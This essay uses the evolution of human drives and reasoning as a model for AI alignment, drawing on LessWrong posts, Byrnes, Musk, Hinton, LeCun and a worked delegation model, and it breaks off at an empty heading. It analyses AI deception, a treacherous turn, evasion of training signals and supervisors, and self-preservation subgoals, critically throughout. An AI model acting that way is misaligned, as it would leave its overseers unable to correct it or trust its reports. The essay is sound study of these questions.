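# The evolution of human reasoning and drives as a model for AI alignment

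## What is being compared, and the terms needed

Human reasoning evolved late, in animals that already had hunger, fear, sexual desire and attachments to one another, and it still largely serves those older motives. Some writers on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) treat this history as a precedent. In their account, the brain's capacity for planning evolved on top of older, less intelligent systems and still serves their goals, so people might likewise get an AI more intelligent than they are to serve human goals. Other writers read the same history as a warning, or deny that the brain works this way.

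A man decides on Sunday night to go to the gym before work, but when the alarm rings on Monday, he stays in his warm bed. His desire to stay comes from a *drive*, an innate source of motivation (such as hunger or the wish for approval) that makes some outcomes rewarding or aversive. His plan came from his *reasoner*, the part of a brain or AI system that models the world and makes plans. Early morning exercise has little immediate appeal, and he needs a model of the world to connect it with a healthy heart in old age. If he had got up, he would have shown *cognitive control*, the ability to act on a plan or rule against a stronger immediate impulse.

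Drives and reasoning usually don't conflict. The Astral Codex Ten post *Willpower, Human and Machine* gives a simple example of how they divide the work, in which natural selection produced hunger and the blogger worked out that opening the fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese would satisfy it.

*The AI Alignment Problem Has Already Been Solved*, a post on the web forum LessWrong that also starts from a person failing to get to the gym, treats such a failure roughly as a drive beating the reasoner. It describes willpower as freedom that the older brain has conceded to the newer one. A commenter beneath the post disagrees, arguing that every motive, noble or base, comes from the older structures. Homework may be unpleasant, but the thought "I did my homework" is rewarding, whereas candy is pleasant but the thought of having eaten it is not. On this view, the man in bed on Monday morning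 is pulled between comfort and something like pride, and his reasoner only brings each to mind.

This disagreement matters because, if the commenter is right, the reasoner has no goals of its own, and nobody needs to explain how the older brain stopped it from pursuing such goals. We would still need to ask whether its plans, as they grow more elaborate, continue to secure what the drives used to secure.

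### Alignment, fitness and proxy goals

*Alignment* means that an AI system pursues what its designers or users intend. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) imagine a household robot without it. The robot correctly infers that the family pet is nutritious but doesn't know what else the pet means to the family, so it serves the pet for dinner. The robot's sound reasoning illustrates the "orthogonality thesis", which Sarma and Hay take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that with some caveats any level of intelligence could go with any final goal. If so, a reasoner's goals must come from something other than its intelligence, and in mammals the drives are the obvious candidate. Sarma and Hay accordingly break human values into mammalian values, human cognition and several millennia of social and cultural history, and suggest that an AI system might start from the mammalian part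 and learn the rest by observation.

Philosophers often use "alignment" in a broader sense. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, define the alignment problem as ensuring that AI systems are properly aligned with "an appropriate set of values". A machine that faithfully served a wicked owner would not meet this standard. The comparison with the brain bears mainly on the narrower sense, because the question is only whether the reasoner serves a drive such as hunger, which is an unlikely source of moral wisdom.

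The position paper *Bounded Alignment* (2025) defines the standard for alignment as behaviour that is almost always acceptable, though not necessarily optimal, to almost everyone it affects. It says people should expect no more of advanced AI than of well-behaved humans and trained animals. Given the example of the man in bed, a precedent drawn from brains could hardly support a higher standard. But this standard may not be high enough. Sarma and Hay point out that small deviations from human values do more damage as an agent grows more capable, and a commenter under the LessWrong post asks whether anyone would give a single human control of the entire nuclear arsenal merely because her values roughly match their own.

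*Inclusive genetic fitness* is an organism's success in passing on its genes, including through its effects on relatives that share them. A childless woman who helps her sister raise four children adds to her own inclusive fitness, because each child carries on average a quarter of her genes. A *proxy goal* is a goal that an organism pursues for its own sake and that went along with the outcome selection favored in past conditions. A taste for sweetness once led people to calories, but a diet drink now satisfies that taste without supplying them.

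Asterisk's magazine essay *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains why animals rely on proxies. A reward for survival or reproduction itself would arrive too late for the animal to learn from, because by then it would be dead or would have failed to mate. Animals instead have intermediate rewards for food, warmth, play, exploration and company.

### Two meanings of inner alignment

*Inner alignment* is agreement between the criterion used to select or train a system and the goals the system acquires. A program trained on mazes whose exits are always green lacks inner alignment if it ends up seeking green things instead of exits. The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which uses it for a specific case. A training process, the "base optimizer", searches through possible algorithms for one that scores well. Sometimes the algorithm it finds is itself an optimizer, a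 "mesa-optimizer", with an objective that may differ from the score. *Outer alignment* is agreement between the score and what the programmers wanted.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, applies the term "inner alignment" to a second arrangement. Byrnes (2020), in *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”*, describes a learner that programmers write by hand and never reset. While it learns, plans and acts, a separate layer monitors it and sends rewards or other signals to steer it. Inner alignment here means that the learner's goals match the formula that computes the rewards.

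His example of a failure is a person who refuses to try a drug for fear of addiction. Suppose an all-powerful designer wanted people to take the drug and built their brains to crave it after the first dose. The craving would form in anyone who took that dose, but a person who understood this in advance could refuse the drug and so protect their present goals from the training signal. Although most people would call this prudent, the designer's training has failed because the learner understood it well enough to avoid it.

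### System 1 and System 2

People in these discussions often map drive and reasoner onto two terms from psychology, System 1 and System 2. System 1 is fast, automatic thought, such as reading a road sign, and System 2 is slow, deliberate thought, such as comparing two mortgages. Several commenters on the LessWrong post equate System 1 with the "monkey brain" and System 2 with the AI, though one of them objects that the two systems are not really distinct processes.

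The first problem with mapping System 1 onto the subcortex and System 2 onto the cortex is anatomical. The *cortex* is the folded outer sheet of the brain, and the *subcortex* is the set of structures beneath it, including the hypothalamus and brainstem. Reading is about as automatic as thought gets, yet it is a learned skill that depends on the cortex. Automatic vision involves both regions. Asterisk describes the superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual system in the midbrain that detects motion, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene. The visual cortex then recognises a friend's face, also without deliberation. System 1 therefore includes both subcortical and cortical processes.

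The speed of a mental process is weak evidence of where in the brain it happens or what motive it serves. A commenter gives the example of a heroin addict who uses careful System 2 reasoning to invent grounds for another dose. The addict's slow thought serves a craving, and a driver's automatic braking may serve a plan made a month before.

### Four comparisons that writers run together

"The brain" and "AI" can line up in at least four ways, and an argument that works for one may be worthless for another.

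| Comparison | Older element | Newer element | What it would have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parties | Old brain = humanity | Cortex = AI system | The old brain held a more capable partner to its goals, by means that people could also use |
| Reward signal | Innate drives = reward signal | Cortex = learned model inside one AI system | Such signals reliably give a learner the intended goals, and developers will build AI this way |
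| Evolution as developer | Evolution = developers | Human beings = AI system | Natural selection resembles AI training closely enough for its results to carry over |
| Language model | Drives = trained dispositions | Reasoning = chain of thought | The dispositions shape the written reasoning, and the written reasoning affects the answer |

*The AI Alignment Problem Has Already Been Solved* compares the two parties through two stories. In the first, someone who wants to start going to the gym pays in advance for a course that begins in two weeks, so that backing out will hurt. In the second, a benign AI under human control learns that an asteroid is coming and keeps quiet. It prepares a defence in secret and reveals it only when people must choose between releasing the AI and dying. The manoeuvre is the same in both, but readers tend to side with the reasoner only in the first. (One commenter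 sides against the reasoner in the gym story too, saying that he identifies with his urges and distrusts his explicit goals.) Byrnes similarly observes that practically every productivity trick is a scheme to manipulate one's own future reward signals. This is awkward for anyone hoping to find reassurance in the brain, because the everyday evidence for trusting the reasoner with freedom includes many cases of it outmanoeuvring its supposed supervisor.

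The two-party comparison also leaves out the designer. As another commenter points out, evolution, not the "monkey brain", produced the prefrontal cortex. But people both build AI systems and have to live with them afterwards. *Alignment as Neural Integration*, a later LessWrong post, identifies a different gap. It describes humans as limbic systems (roughly, the brain's emotional machinery) driving cortices, and current AI as cortex-like processing with nothing limbic underneath.

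In the reward-signal comparison, both halves are parts of one machine, and humanity is its programmer. Byrnes's steered learner is an example. Its programmers can't write the goal directly into the code, because a system that learns its picture of the world from scratch starts with no concept of, say, a paperclip for the code to refer to. They have to let the concept form and use rewards to steer the system towards it. A learner that wanted whatever its signals rewarded would have perfect inner alignment, but it would also have strong reason to tamper with those signals. Byrnes thinks the nearest human equivalent of such a learner is a hedonist, and he would rather steer the machine towards caring about what its programmers intend.

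This comparison also depends on a forecast. Asterisk says that developers do not train language models this way, and that if such models turn out to be sufficient, Byrnes's picture of the brain is of little use for AI safety. Byrnes expects that they will not be sufficient and that researchers will converge on something more like a brain.

The comparison with evolution works at another level and on another timescale. Byrnes lays it out in a later post, *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence). When researchers train a program to play Pac-Man, an outer algorithm edits an inner one, which plays the game. In evolution, natural selection was the outer algorithm and the brain was the inner one. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a critic's post, restates the pessimistic inference people draw from this: evolution is like a loss function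 (the measure of error that training reduces), humans do not want to minimise that loss, and therefore AI systems will not want to minimise theirs. The critic first objects that evolution has no goals to betray, but the restated argument avoids this objection.

Optimists use the same comparison. *Biomimetic alignment* recommends studying how natural selection aligned animals' brains with their genes over 540 million years, and *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* disputes the claim that humans are misaligned with evolution.

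Writers easily switch between discussing evolution and discussing reward signals because both shape the brain. As Byrnes notes, the subcortex steers the cortex during a person's life, while selection acts on the whole brain across generations. But the two processes are very different. Evolution takes decades to test a genotype, which Byrnes likens to machine learning with one adjustment per decade. He supposes that a search over algorithms needs millions of training runs, while a steered learner might need as few as one. Evidence that selection failed to make people care about fitness is therefore not, by itself, evidence that hunger fails to make them care about food.

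The fourth comparison concerns current language models. A model's *chain of thought* is the intermediate text it writes before its answer, and it looks like reasoning. Training also leaves a model with dispositions, such as a readiness to agree with the user, that look a little like drives. Both resemblances may be superficial. *Alignment as Neural Integration* holds that such systems reproduce the outward signs of motivation without any signal that makes some outcomes matter more than others. A tendency to agree could exist without such a signal. The chain of thought may justify an answer the model had already settled on, just as the man in bed may notice his sore knee only after deciding to stay there. If so, an overseer who reads it learns little about what produced the answer.

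### Three questions for the evidence

All the comparisons except the evolutionary one rely in some form on this two-part structure, which the brain may or may not have. Popular versions use the "triune" brain, a discredited scheme of three layers stacked in order of evolutionary age, but the brain could still be divided by function even if that scheme is wrong.

Whether the older drives kept the newer capacity for reasoning on their goals may depend on whether success is measured by the drives themselves or by inclusive genetic fitness, since a person can satisfy the drives and do nothing for fitness.

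The conditions that made this possible may not hold for AI. The LessWrong post stresses that the cortex evolved as part of an animal that already had motives, never as a separate organism, and survived only if the animal did. One of the post's critics adds that brains changed slowly enough for a new design's failures to show before it spread, and doubts that competing AI developers will take as much time.

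## The argument that evolution has already aligned a reasoner

The LessWrong post about the gym and the asteroid began as an exercise. Someone else had tried to solve the AI control problem alone in an hour, and the post's author decided to try too. The author expects many of the conclusions to be flawed, and the title has a question mark after "Solved". The post is a short history of the brain in which each stage corresponds to a way of using an AI system.

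### From narrow tool to trusted planner

The history begins with an animal that can already learn and has motives, such as the sexual drive, that generally lead it to leave offspring. The cortex grows as an extension of this older brain, probably (this is the post's guess) because some social and strategic problems had become too complex for the older mechanisms. At first it resembles a "tool AI", a system that helps with one specific task and doesn't interfere with much else. The older brain controls which tasks the cortex works on and which actions it can suggest.

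Later the cortex resembles an "oracle AI", which answers questions but takes no action. The older brain keeps full control and rarely uses its answers at first. But the answers are useful, so the cortex gradually does more of the work. The post adds that capability and alignment had to grow together, because a cleverer cortex was only an advantage if it served the animal's existing motives. An ape that used its new intelligence to think about prime numbers would have used extra calories on a larger brain for no benefit.

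Willpower comes last. The post compares the older brain's concession to the blank cheque people sometimes give an AI when they have no idea what it is doing but the results seem good. Better means of control made this concession possible. Fear of death makes an animal run from a leopard. In people it also reaches conscious reasoning, which extends it into the far future and concludes in abstract terms that death is bad. A woman of thirty who gives up smoking is acting on that fear, even though she is in no immediate danger.

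No actual negotiation took place, and one commenter describes how the same history could have happened without one. The commenter had long wondered how deliberate reasoning could have appeared by mutation and taken charge of a mind that already worked, since an animal suddenly controlled by an untested process would probably have been useless. The commenter finds it more plausible that a mutant could reason a little, and only when certain cues triggered it. This gave the mutant a small advantage. Sometimes its reasoning made its surroundings safer, which allowed it to reason more often. Eventually reasoning would seem to be in charge, though the older processes were only allowing it to operate more often as the danger decreased.

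This version is easier to believe because it needs only natural selection, but it is less informative about AI because nothing in the process assesses whether the reasoner deserves trust. Animals that reasoned at the wrong moments tended to die and leave fewer descendants than the others. Neither version includes evidence about the brain of any actual ancestor or specifies how well informed and well disposed a reasoner must be before more freedom is beneficial, which is a question for formal models.

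### Tricks that people play on themselves

To show that human reasoners resemble AI systems, the post pairs four things AI researchers fear with four things people do to manage their own motivation.

| Fear | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Treacherous turn | Earns trust, then changes its behaviour when it is too late to stop it | Make a productivity system fun to use, then slip unpleasant work into the habit |
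| Indispensable AI | Sets up complex, unfamiliar situations in which people rely on it more and more | Remove "distractions" when they want to focus |
| Hiding behind the strategic horizon | Does what people want now while shaping a far future that they can't foresee | Make commitments and plan ahead to stay on track with long-term goals |
| Seeking communication channels | Connects itself to the internet and acts without supervision | Build technology that communicates directly from the cortex |

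Some of these pairs fit better than others. A student who leaves her phone in another room has done little to make her reasoner indispensable. But the first and third pairs fit closely, and both show the reasoner getting around the drives it is supposed to serve. A man downloads a running app because he likes collecting badges, and three months later he is running in the rain because his reasoner has used one desire to overcome another.

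The post partly acknowledges how one-sided this is. It says people may be tempted to call the arrangement good for the older brain, but that this is only the reasoner's opinion and "we never stopped to ask". It also describes earning the older brain's trust as a means of gaining more freedom to pursue long-term goals.

One could defend the tricks by their results. The man in the rain will probably be healthier in old age, which will satisfy his drives too. But one could defend the AI that hid the asteroid in the same way. If Byrnes is right that both sides of a struggle over willpower draw on rewards from the older brain, the tricks are harmless, but then evolution never aligned an independent agent and so offers no precedent for aligning an AI.

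A reader of *Inner alignment in the brain*, another post by Byrnes, observes that we are the reasoner in our own heads and want it to win, but we are outside an AI and want its reasoner to lose. Byrnes only partly agrees. He is delighted when a new food changes what he wants, but he would be reluctant to read nihilistic philosophers if he thought they might stop him caring about the future. Most people would probably feel the same. An AI with this attitude would accept the corrections it liked and avoid the others.

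### The objections in the comments

The AI in the asteroid story deceives people for their own good. A hostile AI would deceive them too, and the two would look alike from outside. One commenter argues that people don't fully know their own values, so they need a sign of friendliness that is easier to check than friendliness itself. Honesty is a good candidate, but it can't serve as that sign if friendly AIs also lie.

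The best reply is that the older brain has other evidence about the reasoner. *Inner alignment in the brain* suggests how the subcortex might get some information about what the cortex is thinking. The subcortex can't read a thought directly, because the cortex stores each learned concept in an unpredictable set of neurons. But imagining a spider can make the heart race, much as seeing one does, and the subcortex can detect that change. Byrnes has since revised parts of the mechanism, and he concedes that he has no good evidence for the innate spider detector in his example.

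Even if the mechanism is real, it may fail when the learner is much more capable than its supervisor. A commenter on that post thinks a much stronger cortex could probably find some way to trick the subcortex, and Byrnes agrees. Unless designers take great care, he expects the learner to eventually become clever enough to undermine its supervisor and then keep whatever goals it happens to have. He suggests two possible solutions, though he isn't confident that either would work. The supervisor needn't be simple, since weaker AIs could do the job if they ran faster, in many copies, and with tools for inspecting the stronger AI's internal workings. Alternatively, designers could give the learner a motive from the start not to undermine its supervisor.

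Under the original post, another commenter points out that other people help to constrain each reasoner. Someone whose plans depart too far from ordinary human motives tends to end up in jail or a mental asylum. That is true, but this constraint works because the police are about as intelligent as the people they arrest.

A reasoner might be impossible to supervise usefully even if it never lied. In a fictional memoir, Conitzer imagines humans who are aligned with ants. These humans help with bridge building and defence, which ants can conceive of, but never investigate the world scientifically. He worries that human concepts may likewise be too limited to guide a superintelligent AI. Human drives have evidently not held people back in this way, but they include curiosity, and an overseer without curiosity might have produced something like Conitzer's humans.

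The same critic also raises the issue of speed, arguing that slow change gave natural selection time to expose rare failures and that even culture doesn't change many times in a generation. New technology often develops serious faults after years of reliable service or millions of successful tests. Engineers fix these faults afterwards, but with a powerful AI they may not get the chance.

Several commenters reply that evolution is a stupid process, so if it almost solved the problem by blind search, people who can think ahead should find it easier. One claims that if he worked full-time on improving some bacterium's fitness, he could find an improvement well before evolution did. He says evolution had a planet's worth of processing power and seven orders of magnitude more time, and wasted most of it. His opponent brings up antibiotics, where evolution keeps producing resistant bacteria and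 humans are not guaranteed to win.

Whoever is right, this dispute is about who finds good designs faster, whereas the critic asked how anyone learns that a design is safe. Faster invention makes that harder. Evolution was no better than people at foreseeing failures, but those failures did limited damage because a badly designed animal usually harmed only itself and its offspring. We also see only the lineages that survived.

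The critic also argues that the older brain did nothing to shape the newer one. Nobody decided to become intelligent, and no record explains how the newer brain came to be aligned. People therefore can't copy the method without first working it out, and Byrnes thinks this kind of research is almost completely neglected. But the objection is weaker than it looks, because AI developers can choose what a system learns from, run it many times and look inside it. The older brain could do none of this, so if it succeeded anyway, developers have some reason for hope.

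A more optimistic commenter thinks the method hardly matters. He argues that an AI that people create and raise among themselves will learn human concepts, so its values will roughly match ours. When someone brings up the machine that wants everybody to be happy and grafts smiles onto their faces, he replies that this would be extremely unintelligent, and that values develop gradually along with concepts, so the machine would never get stuck with such a crude value. But understanding what people value doesn't make anyone value it too. A good con man understands his victims' hopes very well without wanting them fulfilled.

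He is also less worried than most people about one person controlling every nuclear weapon. He says this would make nuclear war impossible and leave only the danger of a dictator, whose rule might be unpleasant but wouldn't destroy the world. Few readers will find this standard reassuring when it is applied to AI.

The last main objection is about extinction. A commenter doubts that humanity's rise has done monkeys much good, and notes that the species we most directly descend from, which once lived alongside modern humans, are extinct. Axios's *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines* reports Musk's similar warning that people could end up like monkeys, which were confined to small pockets of the Earth after one primate became much smarter than the rest.

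One answer is that the post concerns parts of a brain, and the older parts are flourishing, since every living person has them. Extinct hominins lost out to other animals, not to their own cortex. This is a fair answer about the past, but people will live alongside a smarter AI as separate animals, not as part of its brain. Even inside one brain, loyalty can weaken over several steps. Another commenter points out that the older brain served the genes and the cortex served the older brain, yet if people ever upload their minds to computers, their genes will have lost completely.

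### A new layer on the brain

The 2026 LessWrong post on neural integration tries to treat people and AI as parts of the same system. It relies on the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis, which holds that primates evolved large brains mainly to cope with social life. In monkeys and apes, neocortex size increases with group size. The post argues that this growth never replaced the older emotional systems and that human decisions still depend on them, citing patients with brain damage who reason well but make disastrous choices. On this view, AI is another layer on top of the cortex and should be answerable to the human limbic system underneath.

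The post uses "answerable" to mean that human values affect an AI's processing while it is still forming a plan, in the way that feelings affect which options occur to a person at all. Someone choosing where to have dinner, for example, doesn't list every building in town and then cross off the ones without food. Being answerable requires more than obedience, because a clever enough AI can carry out an instruction to the letter while defeating its purpose.

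The brain uses the anterior cingulate cortex for this purpose. It lies between the limbic system and the prefrontal cortex and detects conflicts between a person's motives and their plans. The post, following an essay by Tomer Barak, contrasts it with a chat window, which only passes messages, so the user can miss a fluent mistake. A better interface would keep a lasting record of the user's values and earlier positions and compare the AI's output with it. The post doesn't explain how to build one. The comparison is also loose, because the cortex developed under the influence of limbic signals for hundreds of millions of years, while developers add preferences to an AI system comparatively late. According to the post, values added this way are likely to be brittle.

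A commenter on the post objects that the cortex and the drives share a body, so neither can live without the other, whereas a superintelligent AI would be a separate system, potentially able to run a civilisation without humans. This may be the most damaging objection to this family of arguments.

Sharing a body gives the reasoner a stake in the body's survival, because a man who starves can't carry out any of his plans. It also determined which reasoners came to exist, because genes for a cortex that worked against the animal's drives could spread only if the whole animal had offspring. An AI might have a similar stake in human survival, but only while people run its power stations. The post suggests that selection for usefulness shapes AI as selection for survival shaped primates, since people keep using and refining the systems that model their intentions well. It concedes that the resemblance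 may be superficial. People select for the behaviour they can see, so they will also select an AI that only appears to share their aims.

### Musk, Hinton and LeCun

Three of the best-known people in AI have made proposals that would fill this gap in different ways, though none of them was responding to the post.

Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants, proposes joining AI to the brain. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2024, he said that the cortex is much smarter than the limbic system yet largely serves it. His example was that people put an immense amount of thought into having sex, usually without wanting children. He said that phones and computers already form a third layer that helps with this, and mentioned Tinder. In a benign future, he said, AI might also try to make the human limbic system happy, and humans would still be useful as a "source of will". *Inner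 alignment in the brain* quotes an earlier interview in which he made the same point, saying that the monkey brain steers the cortex.

Musk runs into difficulty almost at once in the podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. Fridman suggested that human will is more complicated, since people also want power and want to relieve suffering. Musk replied that power is probably limbic too, and that not everybody wants to relieve suffering. But then he granted that there are "higher level goals", such as understanding the universe, and hoped that AI would share this one. An AI with that goal would have its own purpose and would no longer need humans to supply one.

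Neuralink's long-term aim is to speed up communication between people and AI. Musk said that for an AI capable of terabits per second, talking to a person would be like talking to a tree. Yet the LessWrong post lists direct communication from the cortex as a way for a reasoner to escape its supervision, so his remedy is one of the post's warning signs. A faster connection could also give the AI more influence over the person. Musk later wrote on X, as Futurism reported, that AI will "one-shot the human limbic system", slang for overwhelming it at the first attempt. An AI that aimed to make the limbic system happy might do that. By July 2026 he was telling The Economist that he expected humans to lose control within ten years, according to *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), so he can't have much faith in the precedent.

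Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, makes an argument that doesn't depend on a shared body. He told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that any smart AI will quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that his solution is to give AI "maternal instincts" towards people. He called a mother and her baby the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one.

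The brain would be another such model if the LessWrong post is right, and Hinton's example works in much the same way. The baby cries, the mother's drives make the crying hard to bear, and her reasoner looks for a way to stop it. Here the baby benefits from reasoning done in a different body, which partly answers the commenter's objection. The answer is only partial because mothers evolved to care for babies that carry their genes, and people won't carry the AI's.

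Hinton also argues that the instinct would last. An AI could rewrite its own code to stop caring about people, but it wouldn't want to, because it cares about them. In TMTPost's *Maternal Instincts are Key to AI's Co-existence With Humans*, he compares the AI to a mother asked whether she would like to stop being annoyed by her baby's crying. Most mothers would say no, because they know it would be bad for the baby. The person in Byrnes's example who refused an addictive drug reasoned the same way, though in that case the designer wanted the opposite result. An AI that was indifferent to people would protect its indifference just as firmly, so developers would have to get the instinct right before the AI could rewrite itself. Entrepreneur reports that Hinton said he didn't know how to do this technically. He thinks that if one of these maternal AIs went rogue, only other advanced AIs could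 restrain it.

A baby has limited control over its mother. It can get her out of bed at three in the morning, but she decides where they live, what it eats and whom it meets. Human babies outgrow this dependence, but people might not in Hinton's picture, in which, as quoted by Fortune (2025), "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies." Many people who worry about controlling AI want above all to be able to fire it, and Hinton appears to accept giving that up. A critical 2026 column in TechCentral.ie quotes him as wanting AI mothers rather than AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother". The column calls the proposal sexist and notes that he repeated it on Canadian radio that February.

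Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, would build the drives into the machine. In slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) wrote that drives direct the behaviour of humans and animals, and he proposed machines that reason and plan yet remain steerable and safe. His design has a module called the "intrinsic cost", which defines the machine's basic nature much as instincts define an animal's. For a robot, it would include counterparts of pain, hunger and fear, measured by things like violent impacts, a low battery or dangerous heat. A walking robot might also have a built-in drive to stand up and walk. The rest of the system plans actions that keep the intrinsic cost low, so people would not have to trust the reasoner. *Steering the future of AI*, Digital Watch's summary of one of his talks, reports his view that systems with such objectives and guardrails would be safe by construction.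 He compares the risk to that of flying, which careful engineering and regulation keep low.

*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* grants that his design could lead to a controllable and even kind AI, but only if someone first solves the hard problem of how to write the intrinsic cost module, which LeCun leaves open. A robot can measure its hunger with a battery gauge, but nobody knows what to install so that it cares when a person is hurt. An essayist in Asterisk finds the same gap in AI research generally. Researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have hardly explored which signals should drive the learning, and the essayist suspects that evolution gave the brain many highly specific ones.

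## Models of when to delegate to a better-informed reasoner

A homeowner asks a builder to repair the roof and to spend up to £5,000 without checking back. The homeowner has reason to let the builder decide, because only the builder knows what the roof needs, but also to set a limit, because the builder earns more from a bigger job. Economists call this *delegation*, letting a better-informed agent choose within limits set by the person who delegates. The story of the older brain gradually coming to trust the cortex is also about delegation, but it leaves out how loyal the cortex had to be and what would have protected the animal from a disloyal one. Formal models can answer these questions, at least in simple cases.

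### Short and long leashes

One reason to delegate is that instructions would arrive too late. In *The Robot's Rebellion*, the psychologist Keith Stanovich applies this idea to genes, borrowing a metaphor from the biologist E. O. Wilson, who claimed that genes will always keep culture on a leash. Susan Blackmore's review, also titled *The Robot's Rebellion*, explains that a bacterium is on a short leash, because its genes may specify exactly how it behaves in given circumstances, while animals with longer and more complicated lives are on a longer one. No set of genes could specify a response to everything that might happen to a chimpanzee, so a chimpanzee has general goals and works out for itself how to meet them.

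Stanovich compares a driver, who can correct her car from moment to moment, with the engineers behind a Mars explorer. Signals take so long to reach Mars that NASA's engineers had to give the robot generic goals and a flexible intelligence and let it carry out the mission on its own. Natural selection is far slower than a radio signal. It can make a gene more common in the next generation, but it can't help a particular gazelle that has just seen a lion.

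According to the book, the same brain can be on both kinds of leash. People pull their hands back from a hot pan automatically, but choosing a career leaves a great deal to their reasoning. That freedom lets people pursue interests of their own, and Stanovich thinks a person is sometimes like a Mars explorer run amok. He welcomes this, and the rebellion in his title is people using reason to put their own interests ahead of their genes'. But people who build AI are in the genes' position, so they have to hope that a similar rebellion by AI fails.

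Blackmore accepts most of this analysis but asks why reason should side with the individual and not, say, with the whole ecosystem or with great science and literature. Anyone who models delegation must first answer a version of her question by specifying whose losses count. The reasoner isn't always right, either. In Stanovich's own example, Huckleberry Finn's gut feeling is to help his friend Jim escape from slavery, but the principles he grew up with make him feel guilty about it.

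### The brain as a firm

*The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2008) applies the economics of firms to a single brain. One part of the brain plans and another acts, and the planning part lacks information that the acting part has, as managers do in many firms.

Brocas and Carrillo's 2005 slides set out an early version. A person lives for two periods, decides in each how much to work (n) and consume (c), and can save or borrow at interest. The value of consuming, θ, varies from one period to the next. A "planner", which stands for the prefrontal cortex, cares about both periods and maximises θ₁u(c₁) − n₁ + θ₂u(c₂) − n₂, where u is satisfaction, which rises more and more slowly as consumption increases. A "doer", which stands for the paralimbic cortex, cares only about the present, so in period one it maximises θ₁u(c₁) − n₁. Only the doer knows θ. The planner can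 restrict the doer's choices in any way that doesn't depend on θ.

Without restrictions, the doer would borrow as much as period-two wages could repay, and would work in period one only to consume even more. A planner that knew θ₁ would make the person work as much as possible in period one, because savings earn interest. It would allow more consumption when θ₁ was high, but consumption in that period would not depend on how much the person worked.

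A planner that doesn't know θ₁ can't rely on the doer to report it, because the doer would always claim that consumption was extremely valuable. The planner's best policy is a rule that Brocas and Carrillo (2006), in a working paper of the same title, express as "work more today if you want to consume more today". The doer then accepts the extra work only when it really values the extra consumption, so its choice reveals θ₁. Under this rule, though, the person sometimes works less in period one than a fully informed planner would have wanted, and earns less interest as a result.

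In a variant of the model, the doer also has biased motivations, such as an exaggerated response to temptation. The best rule is then a cap on consumption, or "consume what you want, just don't abuse". Someone who allows himself two glasses of wine at a party and doesn't think about it further follows such a rule.

The model reverses the roles in the LessWrong history, where an ignorant older brain supervised a clever cortex. The far-sighted cortex is now the supervisor, and it lacks the short-sighted system's private information. Both arrangements are plausible, since people often can't tell why they want something, and cravings don't reflect long-term concerns such as a mortgage. According to the slides, little evidence supports either arrangement. They cite neuroscience for the conflict between the systems and for the limits on what one can learn from the other, but they describe the planner's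 authority and the doer's private information as modelling choices with "no evidence yet".

The model reveals little about which part of the brain is in charge, but it shows what a supervisor can do when it knows less than the agent. Requiring the agent to give something up in return works only if the agent dislikes giving it up. Brocas and Carrillo can assume that the agent dislikes work, but nobody knows what an AI system would dislike giving up, or whether it would dislike anything. A cap doesn't depend on what the agent dislikes, so it is worth working out how much protection a cap provides.

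### A worked example

In a simple model, an animal makes one trip for food each day. The distance that is best for its drives, t, is far enough to find food but not so far that the trip wears the animal out. t is equally likely to be anywhere from 0, staying at home, to 1, the longest trip that is ever worthwhile. The reasoner can read the weather and the tracks, so it knows t, but it is too fond of exploring and aims for t + b. The loss is the square of the error, so missing by twice as much is four times as bad.

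If the reasoner has no say, the animal does best by always travelling 0.5, with an average loss of 1/12, or 0.083. If the reasoner has complete freedom, the animal always goes too far by b and loses b². Freedom is therefore better whenever b is below 0.289. Even a reasoner that overshoots every day by a quarter of the range is worth following, because it uses so much information that a fixed habit leaves out.

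Now suppose the animal turns back at a maximum distance k, whatever the reasoner wants. The average loss is b²(k − b) + b³/3 + (1 − k)³/3, which is lowest when k = 1 − b. The loss is then b² − (4/3)b³ for any b up to 0.5.

If b = 0.3, the best cap is 0.7, and it stops the animal on the 60% of days when t is above 0.4. On those days t averages 0.7, so the cap is also the best guess anyone could make without knowing more, and the average loss is 0.03. On the other 40% of days the reasoner does as it likes and the loss is 0.09. The overall average loss is 0.054, much lower than with either complete freedom or none.

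| Bias (b) | Loss with no freedom | Loss with full freedom | Best cap | Loss with best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

At b = 0.5 the animal reaches the cap every day, so the reasoner has no freedom in practice.

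These results assume that b is known. If b is instead uncertain, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the expected loss from complete freedom is the mean squared plus the standard deviation squared, or 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Nine tenths of this loss comes from not knowing what the reasoner wants. Complete freedom is then worse than ignoring the reasoner, although a known bias of 0.1 would be almost harmless.

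A cap still helps. If the bias is equally likely to be 0.4 or −0.2, which gives the same mean and standard deviation, a cap of 0.7 lowers the expected loss to 0.060.

Limits can even make it worthwhile to use a reasoner that might be hostile. Suppose the animal never travels less than 0.3 or more than 0.7. With a perfectly loyal reasoner, its average daily loss would be 0.018, because the right distance sometimes lies outside those limits. With a hostile one that always chose the worst distance allowed, the loss would be 0.223. Ignoring the reasoner gives a loss of 0.083, so using it is better as long as the chance of hostility is below about 32%. That threshold is so high only because the worst outcome in this example is a wasted walk. If a hostile reasoner could lead the animal off a cliff, a much smaller chance would be too high.

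### What trust requires

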